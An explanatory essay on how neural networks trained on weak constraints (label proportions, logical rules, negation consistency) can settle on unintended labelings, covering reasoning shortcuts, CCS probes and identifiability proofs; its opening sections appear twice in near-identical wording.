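# Which labeling a neural network learns when constraints allow many

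## Training on constraints instead of labels, and why many answers fit

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and not spam. People usually train one on examples that someone has labeled individually. In weakly supervised learning, some or all of these labels are replaced by coarser information, such as how many examples in a group are positive, or a rule that the labels must obey. This information constrains the labels, but many different labelings often satisfy it, and a neural network trained on it still ends up with one of them.

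If we know only that two of four examples, a, b, c and d, are positive, six labelings fit, because the positives could be ab, ac, ad, bc, bd or cd. If the real positives are a and b, one of the six labelings is right about all four examples, four are right about two of them, and one, cd, is wrong about all four. Researchers call a group of examples like this a bag, and they call training a classifier of single examples from the proportion of each label in each bag "learning from label proportions". With ten separate bags like this one, 6^10 = 60,466,176 labelings match every bag's proportions exactly.

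### How a network gets a perfect score on any of them

For a yes-or-no question, the network's final output is a single number called the logit, which can be any positive or negative number or zero. A fixed S-shaped function turns the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 5 becomes about 0.993, and a logit of −5 becomes about 0.007. The loss measures how far the outputs are from what the training data require. Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step, it calculates whether slightly increasing each of the network's adjustable weights would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

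With bags, the loss compares the network's outputs for each bag with the bag's known share. In *On Learning from Label Proportions*, Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014) described the general approach of choosing the classifier whose predicted shares come closest to the known ones. A common version averages the predicted probabilities over each bag. If any two of a bag's four examples have a logit of 5 and the other two have −5, the average is exactly 0.5, so the loss is zero. A network flexible enough to set each logit separately can therefore reach zero loss with any of the 60 million labelings.

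The network can also get the average right without labeling anything, by predicting 0.5 for all four examples. *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (Shukla, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) penalizes this solution with a count loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that exactly the right number of examples is positive. When all four predictions are 0.5, six of the sixteen equally likely outcomes have two positives, so the probability is 0.375 and the loss is about 0.98. The loss falls to about 0.03 when two examples have logits of 5 and the other two have logits of −5, and to below 0.001 with logits of 10 and −10.

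These figures are the same whichever two examples get the high logits. The probability of "exactly two positives" is a sum with one term for each of the six labelings, and the loss depends only on that sum, not on how the network divides it among the terms.

Many labelings can still fit under a more demanding loss. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches further statistics besides the average, beginning with pairs. In the four-example bag, the chance that two different members drawn at random are both positive is 1/6. Four predictions of 0.5 give 1/4 and fail the test, but all six labelings give 1/6 and pass, because the target follows from the share and adds no information about individual examples. Ma and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the extra statistics can only narrow the set of best classifiers. This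 is a real gain over many bags, but within this one bag the statistics rule out only noncommittal predictions.

### Three kinds of constraint

The number of labelings that fit a bag depends on its share of positives. If none or all of the four examples are positive, only one labeling fits, and the bag is as informative as ordinary labels. If one or three are positive, four labelings fit. An even split is the worst case. Yu and colleagues point out that if every bag is 50 percent positive, a classifier can predict all the shares perfectly and still get every example wrong. In the small bag above, that classifier picks the labeling cd.

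A logical rule is another kind of constraint. It connects hidden concepts, such as which digit an image shows, to something the training data record. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy case with pairs of handwritten digits, each pair labeled only with its sum. The training set has two pairs: a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. A network that reads each image separately can learn to read the digits correctly, but it can also read the 4 as 5, the 5 as 4, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning a wrong assignment of concepts that still produces the right final answer.

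In the toy case, ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so if the network reads every image of a given digit the same way, 60 readings fit, and 59 of them are wrong. The semantic loss, a standard objective for training on rules, is minus the logarithm of the total probability of all the readings that satisfy the rule. It has the same form as the count loss and likewise doesn't favor any of these readings over the others.

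Sums can still be enough to determine the correct reading. Adding two training pairs, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, rules out all the others. According to Marconato and colleagues, the complete task has no shortcut if a single network reads each digit image separately.

Negation consistency, the remaining kind, requires only that a statement and its denial get opposite answers, so it needs no outside facts about the data. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) examines a method that applies this constraint to language models, which are networks trained to predict text. The method completes a question in two ways, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", to form a contrast pair. It runs each text through the language model and records the activations, which are the numbers computed at a chosen layer. A probe, a small classifier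 trained on these activations while the language model stays fixed, then scores both texts. The probe's training objective, contrast-consistent search (CCS), favors confident and opposite scores.

A contrast pair is in effect a bag of two texts, one of which is true. Two labelings fit each pair, so 2^10 = 1,024 labelings fit a set of ten questions. One labels every text correctly, another marks every text that ends in "Yes" as true, and a third depends on whether the question mentions an animal. Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions, however irrelevant, corresponds to a probe with the best possible loss.

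Consistency rules can be looser than this. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) has a language model label data under rules such as "two different answers to the same problem cannot both be true". That rule permits three labelings of a pair of answers, since both may be false.

### Admissible, representable, reached

A labeling assigns one label to every example in a dataset. An admissible labeling satisfies every constraint used in training, and the intended labeling is the one the designers want. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) formalizes this distinction for logical rules by defining a solution set of all assignments that satisfy every rule. The intended assignment is one member of the set, and every other member is a shortcut. By this count, the bag of four has 5 wrong but admissible labelings, the two sums have 59, and the ten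 questions have 1,023.

These counts don't predict what a trained network will do. Xu separates "what symmetry permits, what architecture realizes, and what optimization selects", and this distinction is also useful for bags and contrast pairs.

Whether a labeling is admissible depends only on the constraints and the data, so one can work out the admissible labelings by hand, or with a counting program, before choosing a network.

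The network's design determines which of these labelings it can represent. If each of the four examples in the bag is a single number, with a smallest and d largest, and the classifier can only cut the line once, it can produce ab or cd but not the other four labelings. The shared digit reader in the sums has a similar limit, since it can't call the same image a 4 in one sum and a 5 in another. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, can be less restricted than the single cut. One layer of a large language model has thousands of activations, and when there are at least as many activations as examples, a linear classifier can in general produce any labeling.

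It is harder to predict which of the representable labelings training will reach. If the network starts at 0.5 for all four examples, the slope of the count loss is zero in every direction, so gradient descent doesn't change the predictions. Raising any two predictions slightly and lowering the other two by the same amount would reduce the loss equally, whichever two rise. Something other than the constraint has to determine which two rise. It may be the random starting weights, or it may be that the network processes a and b similarly, so a change that raises the prediction for one also raises it for the other.

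Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit its training signal equally well. The architecture, the loss, the optimizer and the features a network acquired in earlier training can all contribute to it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that probes for arbitrary properties exist, but note that this doesn't establish that a real probe can express them or that training finds them. They leave that question to inductive bias, and say they know of no robust argument that it favors the truth. In Xu's experiments with digit arithmetic, trained networks left unused many ambiguities they could have represented, which suggests that training doesn't find every solution a network can express.

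Researchers suspect that training favors salient features, which are properties of the inputs that account for much of the variation in a network's internal activations and are therefore easy to pick up. For example, texts in a contrast pair that end in "Yes" differ from those that end in "No" in a large and regular way, so a probe could learn the last word. Researchers subtract the average activation of each group before they train the probe, which removes much of the difference, but they can only do this because they know which feature to remove. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) worry about datasets where another feature, such as political leaning, is more salient to the model than truth and people can't detect it.

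Some training methods choose a labeling explicitly. In *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm that gives each example in a bag a definite but provisional label, so that the labels match the bag's given class proportions. They then train the classifier on both the labels and the proportions. The method uses one admissible labeling at a time, and that choice can be inspected.

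### Why people train this way

Often the individual labels exist but nobody is allowed to see them. Governments publish votes by area and keep the ballots secret, and health authorities release disease rates by ZIP code. Shukla and colleagues give the example of coronavirus infection rates, which were reported by state and county during the pandemic. Online advertising also uses aggregate data, for similar reasons. Privacy gives some people a reason to want constraints that are too loose to determine individual labels. As Yu and colleagues note, if published vote shares and a few harmless attributes are enough to recover how a person voted, then publishing the shares reveals that person's vote.

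In other cases, the concepts could be labeled, but doing so takes a lot of work. Recording whether a car should stop is much easier than marking every pedestrian and traffic light in the same dashcam footage, so designers supervise only the decision and rely on a rule to constrain the concepts. Medical images are also laborious to label.

Constraints might also help with questions that people can't answer reliably. Wen and colleagues expect human supervision to fail for models with superhuman abilities. They hope that a language model has already learned concepts such as mathematical correctness from its training text, so that a few consistency requirements might be enough to bring them out. This is the most ambitious use of constraints, and I think a wrong labeling would be hardest to notice here.

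## Training on constraints instead of labels, and why many answers fit

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and not spam. People usually train one on individually labeled examples. In weakly supervised learning, some or all of those labels are missing, and the training data instead include coarser information, such as how many examples in a group are positive or a rule that the labels must obey. Many different labelings of the same data often satisfy these constraints, but a neural network trained on them still ends up with one.

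Suppose we know only that two of four examples, a, b, c and d, are positive. Six labelings fit: the positives may be ab, ac, ad, bc, bd or cd. If the real positives are a and b, one labeling is right about all four examples, four are right about two, and cd is wrong about all four. Researchers call a group of examples like this a bag. In "learning from label proportions", they train a classifier to label single examples using the share of each label in each bag. Ten separate bags like this one allow 6^10 = 60,466,176 labelings that match every share exactly.

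### How a network gets a perfect score on any of them

For a yes-or-no question, the network outputs one number, the logit, which can be any real number. A fixed S-shaped function turns the logit into a probability, so 0 becomes 0.5, 5 becomes about 0.993, and −5 becomes about 0.007. The loss measures how far the outputs are from what the training data require. Gradient descent lowers the loss by working out whether a slight increase in each adjustable weight would raise or lower it, moving each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeating this many times.

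With bags, the loss compares the outputs with a known share. In *On Learning from Label Proportions*, Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014) gave the general form of this approach, which chooses the classifier whose predicted shares come closest to the known ones. A common version predicts each bag's share by averaging the predicted probabilities over the bag. If any two of the four examples have a logit of 5 and the other two have −5, the average is exactly the known share of 0.5, so the loss is zero. A network flexible enough to set each logit separately can reach zero loss on every bag with any of the 60 million labelings.

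The loss on the average also reaches zero if all four predictions are 0.5, even though the network has then labeled none of the examples. *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (Shukla, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a count loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that exactly the right number of examples is positive. With all four predictions at 0.5, six of the sixteen equally likely outcomes have two positives, so the probability is 0.375 and the loss is about 0.98. The loss falls to about 0.03 with logits of 5 and −5, and to below 0.001 with logits of 10 and −10.

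These figures are the same whichever two examples get the high logits. The probability of "exactly two positives" is the sum of the probabilities of the six labelings, and the loss depends only on this sum, not on how the network divides it among the labelings.

A more demanding loss doesn't change this. In *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) match other statistics besides the average, beginning with pairs. In the four-example bag, the chance that two different members drawn at random are both positive is 1/6. Four predictions of 0.5 give 1/4, so the loss penalizes them. But each of the six labelings gives exactly 1/6, because the target is computed from the share of positives and adds no information about individual examples. Ma and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the extra statistics can only narrow the set of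 best classifiers. That may help over many bags, but within this one bag it rules out only the four predictions of 0.5 and leaves all six labelings.

### Three kinds of constraint

The number of labelings that fit a bag depends on its share of positives. If none or all of the four examples are positive, only one labeling fits, and the bag is as informative as ordinary labels. With one or three positives, four labelings fit. An even split is the worst case. Yu and colleagues point out that if every bag is 50 percent positive, a classifier can predict all the shares perfectly and still get every example wrong. In the small bag above, that classifier labels c and d positive.

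A constraint can also be a logical rule that connects hidden concepts, such as which digit an image shows, to something the training data record. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with pairs of handwritten digits, each labeled only with its sum. The training set has two pairs: a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. A network that reads each image separately can learn the correct digits, but it can also read the 4 as 5, the 5 as 4, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. A wrong assignment of concepts that still produces the right final answer is called a reasoning shortcut.

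In the toy case, ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so if the network reads every image of a given digit the same way, 60 readings fit, and 59 of them are wrong. The semantic loss, a standard training objective for rules, is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all readings that satisfy the rule. It has the same form as the count loss and also depends only on this total.

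Sums can still be enough to determine the correct labeling. Adding two training pairs, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, rules out every reading but the correct one. According to Marconato and colleagues, the complete task has no shortcuts when a single network reads each digit image separately.

Negation consistency requires only that a statement and its denial get opposite answers, so it needs no outside facts about the data. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) examines a method that applies this constraint to language models, which are networks trained to predict text. The method completes a question in two ways, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", to form a contrast pair. Researchers run each text through the language model and record its activations, the numbers that a chosen layer computes. A probe, a small classifier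 trained on these activations while the language model stays fixed, then scores both texts. Its training objective, contrast-consistent search (CCS), favors confident and opposite scores.

A contrast pair is in effect a bag of two texts, one of which is true. Two labelings fit each pair, so ten questions allow 2^10 = 1,024 labelings. One of them gives all the correct answers. Another calls every text that ends in "Yes" true. A third calls the "Yes" text true if the question mentions an animal, and the other text true if it doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions, however irrelevant, corresponds to a probe with the best possible loss.

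Consistency rules can be looser than this. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) have a language model label data under rules such as "two different answers to a math problem cannot both be correct." This rule allows three labelings of a pair of different answers, since either one may be correct or both may be wrong.

### Admissible, representable, reached

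A labeling assigns one label to every example in a dataset. An admissible labeling satisfies every constraint used in training, and the intended labeling is the one the designers want. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) formalizes this distinction for logical rules. The assignments that satisfy every rule form a solution set, which includes the intended assignment, and the number of shortcuts is the size of the set minus one. By this count, the bag of four has 5 wrong but admissible labelings, the two sums have 59, and the ten questions have 1,023.

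These counts don't show what a trained network will do. Xu separates "what symmetry permits, what architecture realizes, and what optimization selects", a distinction that is also useful for bags and contrast pairs.

The constraints and the data alone determine which labelings are admissible, so one can work them out by hand or with a counting program before choosing a network.

The network's design determines which of these labelings it can represent. Suppose each of the four examples in the bag is a single number, with a the smallest and d the largest, and the classifier can only split the number line at one point. It can then produce ab or cd, but not the other four labelings. The shared digit reader is limited in a similar way, since it can't read the same image as a 4 in one sum and a 5 in another. A linear probe on a large language model can be much less restricted, even though it only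 computes a weighted sum of the activations. One layer has thousands of activations, and a linear classifier can in general produce any labeling when there are at least as many activations as examples.

Predicting which of the representable labelings training will reach is harder. If the network starts at 0.5 for all four examples, the slope of the count loss is zero in every direction, so gradient descent doesn't change the predictions. Raising any two predictions slightly and lowering the other two by the same amount reduces the loss equally, whichever two are raised. Something other than the constraint therefore has to determine which two go up. It may be the random starting weights, or that a and b produce similar activations, so a change that raises one prediction also raises the other.

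Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit its training signal equally well. The architecture, the loss, the optimizer and the features a network learned in earlier training can all contribute to it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that probes for arbitrary properties exist, but they state that this doesn't establish that a real probe can express them or that training finds them. They argue that what training finds depends on inductive bias, and they know of no robust argument that it favors the truth. Inductive bias can also keep a network from making errors that the constraints allow. In Xu's digit-arithmetic experiments, trained networks produced no shortcut at twelve target values where the architecture would have permitted one.

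Salient features are one suspected source of bias. A salient feature is a property of the inputs that accounts for much of the variation in a network's internal activations, which makes it easy to pick up. One example is the last word of each text in a contrast pair. Texts that end in "Yes" differ from texts that end in "No" in a large and regular way, so a probe could learn the word instead of truth. Researchers know about this feature, so they can remove much of the difference by subtracting each group's average activation before they train the probe. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, worry about datasets where something else, such as political leaning, is more salient to the model than truth and people can't detect it.

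Some training methods choose a labeling explicitly, so it can at least be inspected. In *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm to give each example in a bag a definite provisional label, so that the labels match the bag's proportions. They then train the classifier on both these labels and the proportions.

### Why people train this way

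Often the individual labels exist, but the people training the model aren't allowed to see them. Governments publish votes by area but keep ballots secret, and health authorities release disease rates by ZIP code. Shukla and colleagues give the example of coronavirus infection rates, which were released by state and county during the pandemic. Many sets of individual labels can fit the same published totals, which makes learning harder but also protects voters' privacy. Yu and colleagues note that a model that recovers individual labels from published shares and a few non-confidential attributes may expose the information that the grouping was supposed to hide.

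In other cases, marking every pedestrian and traffic light in dashcam footage takes much more work than recording whether the car should stop, so designers label only the decision and rely on a rule to constrain the concepts. Medical images raise a similar problem.

Constraints might also be useful for questions that people can't answer reliably. Wen and colleagues expect good human supervision to be difficult or impossible to get for models with superhuman abilities. They hope a language model has already learned concepts such as mathematical correctness from its training text, so that training without outside labels can bring them out. This is the most ambitious use of constraints, and probably the one where a wrong labeling would be hardest to notice.

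### Why a good score on the constraint can hide a wrong labeling

All admissible labelings satisfy the constraint, so a score that measures only the constraint can't rank them. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that always mistakes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians makes the right decision on every image, even if the training data contain every combination of the two. But if someone reuses the network's concepts in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on with pedestrians in the road, because the network labels them as red lights.

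Testing on held-out bags can rule out only some unintended labelings. A network that had memorized an arbitrary labeling of its training bags would probably get the share of positives in new bags wrong, so the test would catch it. The test can't detect labelings that also satisfy the constraint on new data, such as the exact reverse of the intended labeling when every bag is half positive.

People's labels can also be consistent but wrong. Wen and colleagues asked five annotators which of two blog posts a man had written, with the rule that if A is the likelier one, B is not. The annotators' labels always obeyed the rule but were right only 60 percent of the time, and the errors could be detected only by checking the labels against the bloggers' self-reported gender. Experiments on which labeling a network learns therefore keep a set of true labels out of training and use it for scoring.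 Canavan and colleagues do this, but acknowledge that no such labels would be available for real tasks beyond human ability.

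## Proofs of what proportions and logical rules determine

A proof can sometimes show, before training, whether a constraint allows a wrong labeling. For label proportions, the main theorems give conditions under which any classifier that predicts the proportions correctly must also label most individual examples correctly. For logical rules, one can count how many interpretations of the hidden concepts fit the training data.

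### From correct shares to correct labels

Yu and colleagues' framework, empirical proportion risk minimization, searches a fixed family of classifiers. It chooses the one whose predicted label proportions have the smallest total error across the training bags. Each classifier gives every example a definite label, so none can predict 0.5 for all of them.

A classifier that matches the training bags might still get the shares of new bags wrong. Let r be the number of examples in a bag, ε the extra error we are willing to tolerate on new bags, and δ the chance of failure we accept. Yu and colleagues prove that the average error on new bags exceeds the error on the training bags by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number m of training bags satisfies

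m ≥ (64/ε²) × (2V ln(12r/ε) + ln(4/δ)).

V is the VC dimension of the family, the largest number of examples that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with ten features, it is 11. With bags of ten examples, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula gives about 1.03 million bags. With bags of 100, it gives about 1.35 million. Worst-case bounds like this one are usually far too pessimistic to use for planning. The slow growth with bag size is more informative, since making the bags ten times as large raises the number required by less than a third.

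The theorem requires the bags to be independent draws from one distribution, but the examples inside a bag can depend on each other in any way, so a bag can be a group of neighbors. It also requires a limited family of classifiers. A network that can fit any labeling of its m × r training examples has a VC dimension of at least m × r. The right-hand side is then larger than m no matter how many bags there are, so the theorem guarantees nothing for such a network.

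Even correct shares on new bags don't guarantee correct labels in general, but they do guarantee that most labels are correct if the bags are nearly pure, meaning that almost all the examples in a bag have the same label. Suppose 95 of a bag's 100 examples are positive, and a classifier's predicted share of positives is off by at most two percentage points. The classifier can wrongly label at most five examples positive, because the bag has only five negatives. It can wrongly label at most seven negative, because with eight its predicted share would be more than two points too low. So at least 88 labels are right. In general, if a fraction 1 − η of the bag has the same label and the predicted share is off by at most ε, at least a fraction 1 − 2η − ε of the labels are right.

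This argument holds however the bags were formed, and it allows some exceptions. If 10 percent of the bags are less pure than this and the classifier does not match the share in another 5 percent, the guaranteed fraction over many bags is about 0.85 × 0.88, or 75 percent.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the purity bound is the best possible without further assumptions. In the bag with 95 positives, a classifier can label the five negatives positive and five of the positives negative. It then predicts the correct share of positives but gets ten labels wrong. The guaranteed fraction of correct labels falls to zero as the split approaches even.

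### What random and overlapping bags add

A classifier that reverses every label matches the bag proportions only if every bag is exactly half positive. If the bags are instead random samples from a population that is half positive, some will have more positives than negatives by chance, and the classifier will get the proportions of those bags wrong.

Bags of two examples are enough to show this. Let q be the classifier's error rate on single examples, and suppose that it labels the right share of the whole population positive, so that false positives and false negatives are equally common. It gets a bag's share of positives right if both labels are right or if it makes one error of each kind, which happens with probability (1 − q)² + q²/2. A classifier with an error rate of 10 percent matches 81.5 percent of the bags, and one that reverses every label matches 50 percent. Only a classifier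 without errors matches all of them, and any match rate above 50 percent corresponds to exactly one error rate.

Yu and colleagues derive the formula for bags of any size and find the same pattern. Above some threshold, a higher match rate always means a lower error rate on single examples. The threshold rises with bag size. For large bags and match rates near 100 percent, the error rate that a given match rate allows also grows roughly in proportion to bag size. Large bags are therefore much less informative about individuals, even though they hardly affect how well the shares themselves generalize. The formula doesn't depend on the population's share of positives. The result also covers bags from several districts with different shares, as long as the people in each bag are a random sample from one district and the classifier gets the overall share right in each district.

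Overlap between bags can also determine individual labels. If exactly one of Ann and Bob is positive and exactly one of Bob and Carol is positive, then either Bob alone is positive or Ann and Carol both are. If a third bag contains Ann and Carol and both are positive, Bob must be negative. Yu and colleagues prove an approximate version for a finite population whose members each enter a bag independently and with the same small probability. If the share error is below ε in nearly all bags, the number of misclassified members is at most C × ε² × the average bag size × the population size, for some unspecified constant C. The theorem applies only when the average bag is large enough.

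Published shares usually describe a whole district, while the researcher has the attributes of only some residents. Yu and colleagues point out that this is manageable if those residents are a random sample. By their formula, 738 residents are enough to give a 95 percent probability that the sample's share is within five percentage points of the published one. But each district is then a very large bag, so this helps more with predicting shares than individual votes.

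Real bags often aren't random samples. Ma and colleagues note that voters in one region tend to vote alike, and that advertising platforms group users by fixed attributes. Their moment-matching method therefore makes weaker assumptions, namely that bags are independent draws from one distribution and that an example's label depends on its own features, not on the rest of its bag. They prove that the best possible classifier remains among the solutions, but acknowledge that their analysis doesn't by itself guarantee that training on more data will produce that classifier.

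When bags are evenly split, the statistics can't distinguish a labeling from its reverse, because reversing every label changes none of them. Using the full probability of each bag's label counts wouldn't help, since it also stays the same. It also takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. For bags of 64 examples and ten classes, the running time of the best method that Ma and colleagues cite scales as 64^9, or about 2 × 10^16.

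### Solving for the class averages

Shares can also reveal the average features of each class without revealing any individual label. Suppose that one bag is 80 percent positive and has an average feature value of 0.6, while another is 20 percent positive and has an average of −0.6. If the positives have the same average P in both bags, and the negatives the same average N, then

0.8P + 0.2N = 0.6

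0.2P + 0.8N = −0.6.

Adding the equations gives P + N = 0, and subtracting them gives P − N = 2. The positives therefore average 1 and the negatives −1.

If both bags are half positive, the left side is 0.5P + 0.5N in both equations, so the second bag adds no information. With a bag average of 0, the values 1 and −1 fit, but so do −1 and 1, or 5 and −5. Nearly equal shares make the estimate sensitive to sampling error, because the gap between the class averages is the gap between the bag averages divided by the gap between the shares. If sampling error changes the gap between the bag averages by 0.02, the estimated gap between the classes changes by about 0.03 when the shares are 80 and 20 percent, but by 0.5 when they are 52 and 48 percent.

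Yu and colleagues credit this method to *Estimating Labels from Label Proportions* (Quadrianto, Smola, Caetano and Le, 2009), which uses the estimated averages to fit a probabilistic classifier. Logistic regression shows why averages can be enough. For an input x, a weight w and a label y of 1 or −1, the log-probability of the label can be written as ywx − ln(e^(wx) + e^(−wx)). Only the first term contains y, so the labels affect the total log-probability only through the sum of yx over all examples, which the class averages and sizes determine. Any two labelings with the same class sizes and averages therefore lead to the same classifier, so the method can arrive at a single classifier without choosing among the admissible labelings of its training bags.

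This works only if each class has the same average in every bag. Suppose the bags are two voting districts and the feature measures how urban a person's street is. Within each district the feature is unrelated to the vote, so supporters and opponents both average 0.6 in the urban district and −0.6 in the rural one. The equations still give class averages of 1 and −1, and a classifier that relies on them will sort people by district. Yu and colleagues call the independence assumption behind the 2009 method restrictive, and it fails in this example.

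### Counting the readings that satisfy a rule

For logical rules, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give an exact way of counting the alternatives. Let g stand for the true concepts in an input, such as the digits (4, 5), and let rule(g) be the answer that follows from them, such as the sum 9. A map α assigns to each g the concepts that the network reports. If the network confuses 4 and 5, then α(4, 5) = (5, 4). The map is admissible if

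rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

The intended map leaves every g unchanged. Every other admissible map is a deterministic reasoning shortcut, where "deterministic" means that the network assigns all its probability to one reading. The number of shortcuts is again the number of admissible maps minus one, counting only maps that the network can represent.

The formula depends on two assumptions. The input has to contain enough information to recover the concepts, which it doesn't if a van hides the pedestrian. The concepts also have to determine the answer, as two digits determine their sum.

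In the earlier example with the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network that reads each image separately can map the four digits in 10^4 = 10,000 ways, of which 60 are admissible, as already counted. If the training data include every pair, only one map is admissible. The doubles are enough to prove this, because two images of the same digit d have the sum 2d, so 2α(d) = 2d and α(d) = d. Pairs of different digits would also be enough. For example, the three sums 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5 have only one solution.

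If more than one map is admissible, the intended concepts can't be identified from the training signal. More examples of the same combinations don't help, because every admissible map predicts their sums correctly. Another task can reveal the error, as in the ambulance example. A network that labels 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets their sum right but gives their product as 4 instead of 6.

A single shortcut also creates infinitely many other optimal solutions. For example, a network could give (4, 5) and (5, 4) probabilities of 50 percent each, or 30 and 70 percent, and its predicted sum would always be 9. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under their two assumptions, every optimal solution is a mixture of admissible deterministic maps, so if there is only one such map, it is the only optimum.

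Many networks can't represent these mixtures, because they predict each concept independently. If such a network gives each of the two images a 50 percent chance of being a 4 and a 50 percent chance of being a 5, the sum is 9 only half the time, and otherwise it is 8 or 10. To get the lowest possible loss, the network has to put all its probability on one reading of the pair, which can be any of the ten that add up to 9.

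The count also leaves out labelings that give different labels to images of the same digit. With a hundred different image pairs that each show a 4 and a 5, a network that could memorize each pair would have 10^100 admissible labelings, while the formula gives ten. The formula measures only ambiguity about what the concepts mean.

### Four things that change the count

Marconato and colleagues identify four factors that determine whether shortcuts exist: the rule, the combinations in the training data, the maps the network can represent, and the loss. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues gives the same list.

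Some rules leave alternatives even if the training data are complete. The parity of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Four of the eight combinations have parity 0 and four have parity 1, so a network that processes all three bits together can map each combination to any of the four with the same parity, which gives 4^8 = 65,536 admissible maps. A second rule about the same concepts can remove alternatives. If the two pairs of digits in the earlier example also come with their products, 20 and 6, only the correct reading of each pair and its reverse fit, so 4 of the 60 readings remain.

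Wider coverage and labels for some of the concepts help for the same reason. A label that identifies the 4 also determines the 5, which leaves 6 of the 60 readings. A second label, for the 3, leaves only the correct reading.

How much the data help depends on the network, as the number of admissible maps for digit sums shows:

| Training pairs | Network reads each image separately | Network reads both images together |
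|---|---|---|
| 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 | 60 | 60 |
| The same, plus 5 + 5 and 5 + 3 | 1 | 4,860 |
| All 100 ordered pairs | 1 | about 5 × 10^78 |

A network that processes both images together can label a 5 differently next to a 3 than next to a 4. The number of possible maps therefore grows with each new pair in the data. One of the maps in the last row labels every digit correctly but outputs the pair in reverse order.

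Reading each bit separately also narrows the possible maps for parity, but it doesn't always leave only the correct one. If the network has a different reader for each of three bits, 4 of the 65,536 maps remain, because flipping any two bits leaves the parity unchanged. If it uses the same reader for all three, only the correct map remains. With two bits, however, even a single reader can swap 0 and 1 throughout and still get every parity right.

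Changing the loss can exclude maps that satisfy the rule. Marconato and colleagues analyze a reconstruction penalty, which requires another network to redraw the input from the concepts the first network outputs and from separate variables for style, such as handwriting. If the first network outputs a 3 for every 2 and every 4, its output doesn't determine which digit to draw. If the redrawing has to work for each image separately, the four digits in the two sums must be read as four different digits, which leaves 36 of the 60 readings. The proof assumes that the style variables contain no information about the digit. Without that assumption, the image could be redrawn from the style alone, and the penalty would exclude nothing.

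Changing only the method of logical reasoning is less promising because, according to Marconato and colleagues, shortcuts depend mainly on the rule. They show that some of the same shortcuts are optimal for a system that calculates exact probabilities, one trained with the semantic loss, and one that uses fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true.

### Checking and repairing a set of rules

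Counting by hand soon becomes impractical. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the question as a constraint satisfaction problem. The variables are the network's outputs, the values are the concept names, and a solution gives each variable a value so that all the constraints hold. Most of the theory assumes a one-to-one assignment, which uses each name exactly once.

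The main example has four outputs that should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3. One rule requires the outputs for 0 and 3 to add up to 3, and another requires the same of the outputs for 1 and 2. There are four ways to satisfy the first rule, and the two remaining numbers can then be assigned in either order, so eight one-to-one assignments are valid.

One warning sign is that exchanging two names in the intended assignment produces another valid one, as exchanging 1 and 2 does in this example. Takemura and colleagues prove that this can never happen if the intended assignment is the only valid one, because exchanging two names always produces a different assignment. For ten digits, one can quickly try all 45 exchanges, whereas there are 3,628,800 one-to-one assignments.

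Passing this test doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are all valid. Exchanging any two names breaks a rule, but moving all three names along by one doesn't. Takemura and colleagues add that several assignments can be valid even when no renaming keeps every valid assignment valid. They leave open which simple conditions would guarantee a unique answer.

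A fast test that works for every set of rules probably doesn't exist. Takemura and colleagues prove the following:

- Deciding whether the intended assignment is the only valid one is coNP-complete. One shortcut is enough to show that it isn't, but there may be no short proof that it is.
- Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true.
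- Finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes every shortcut, when the constraints have to come from a given list, is NP-hard.

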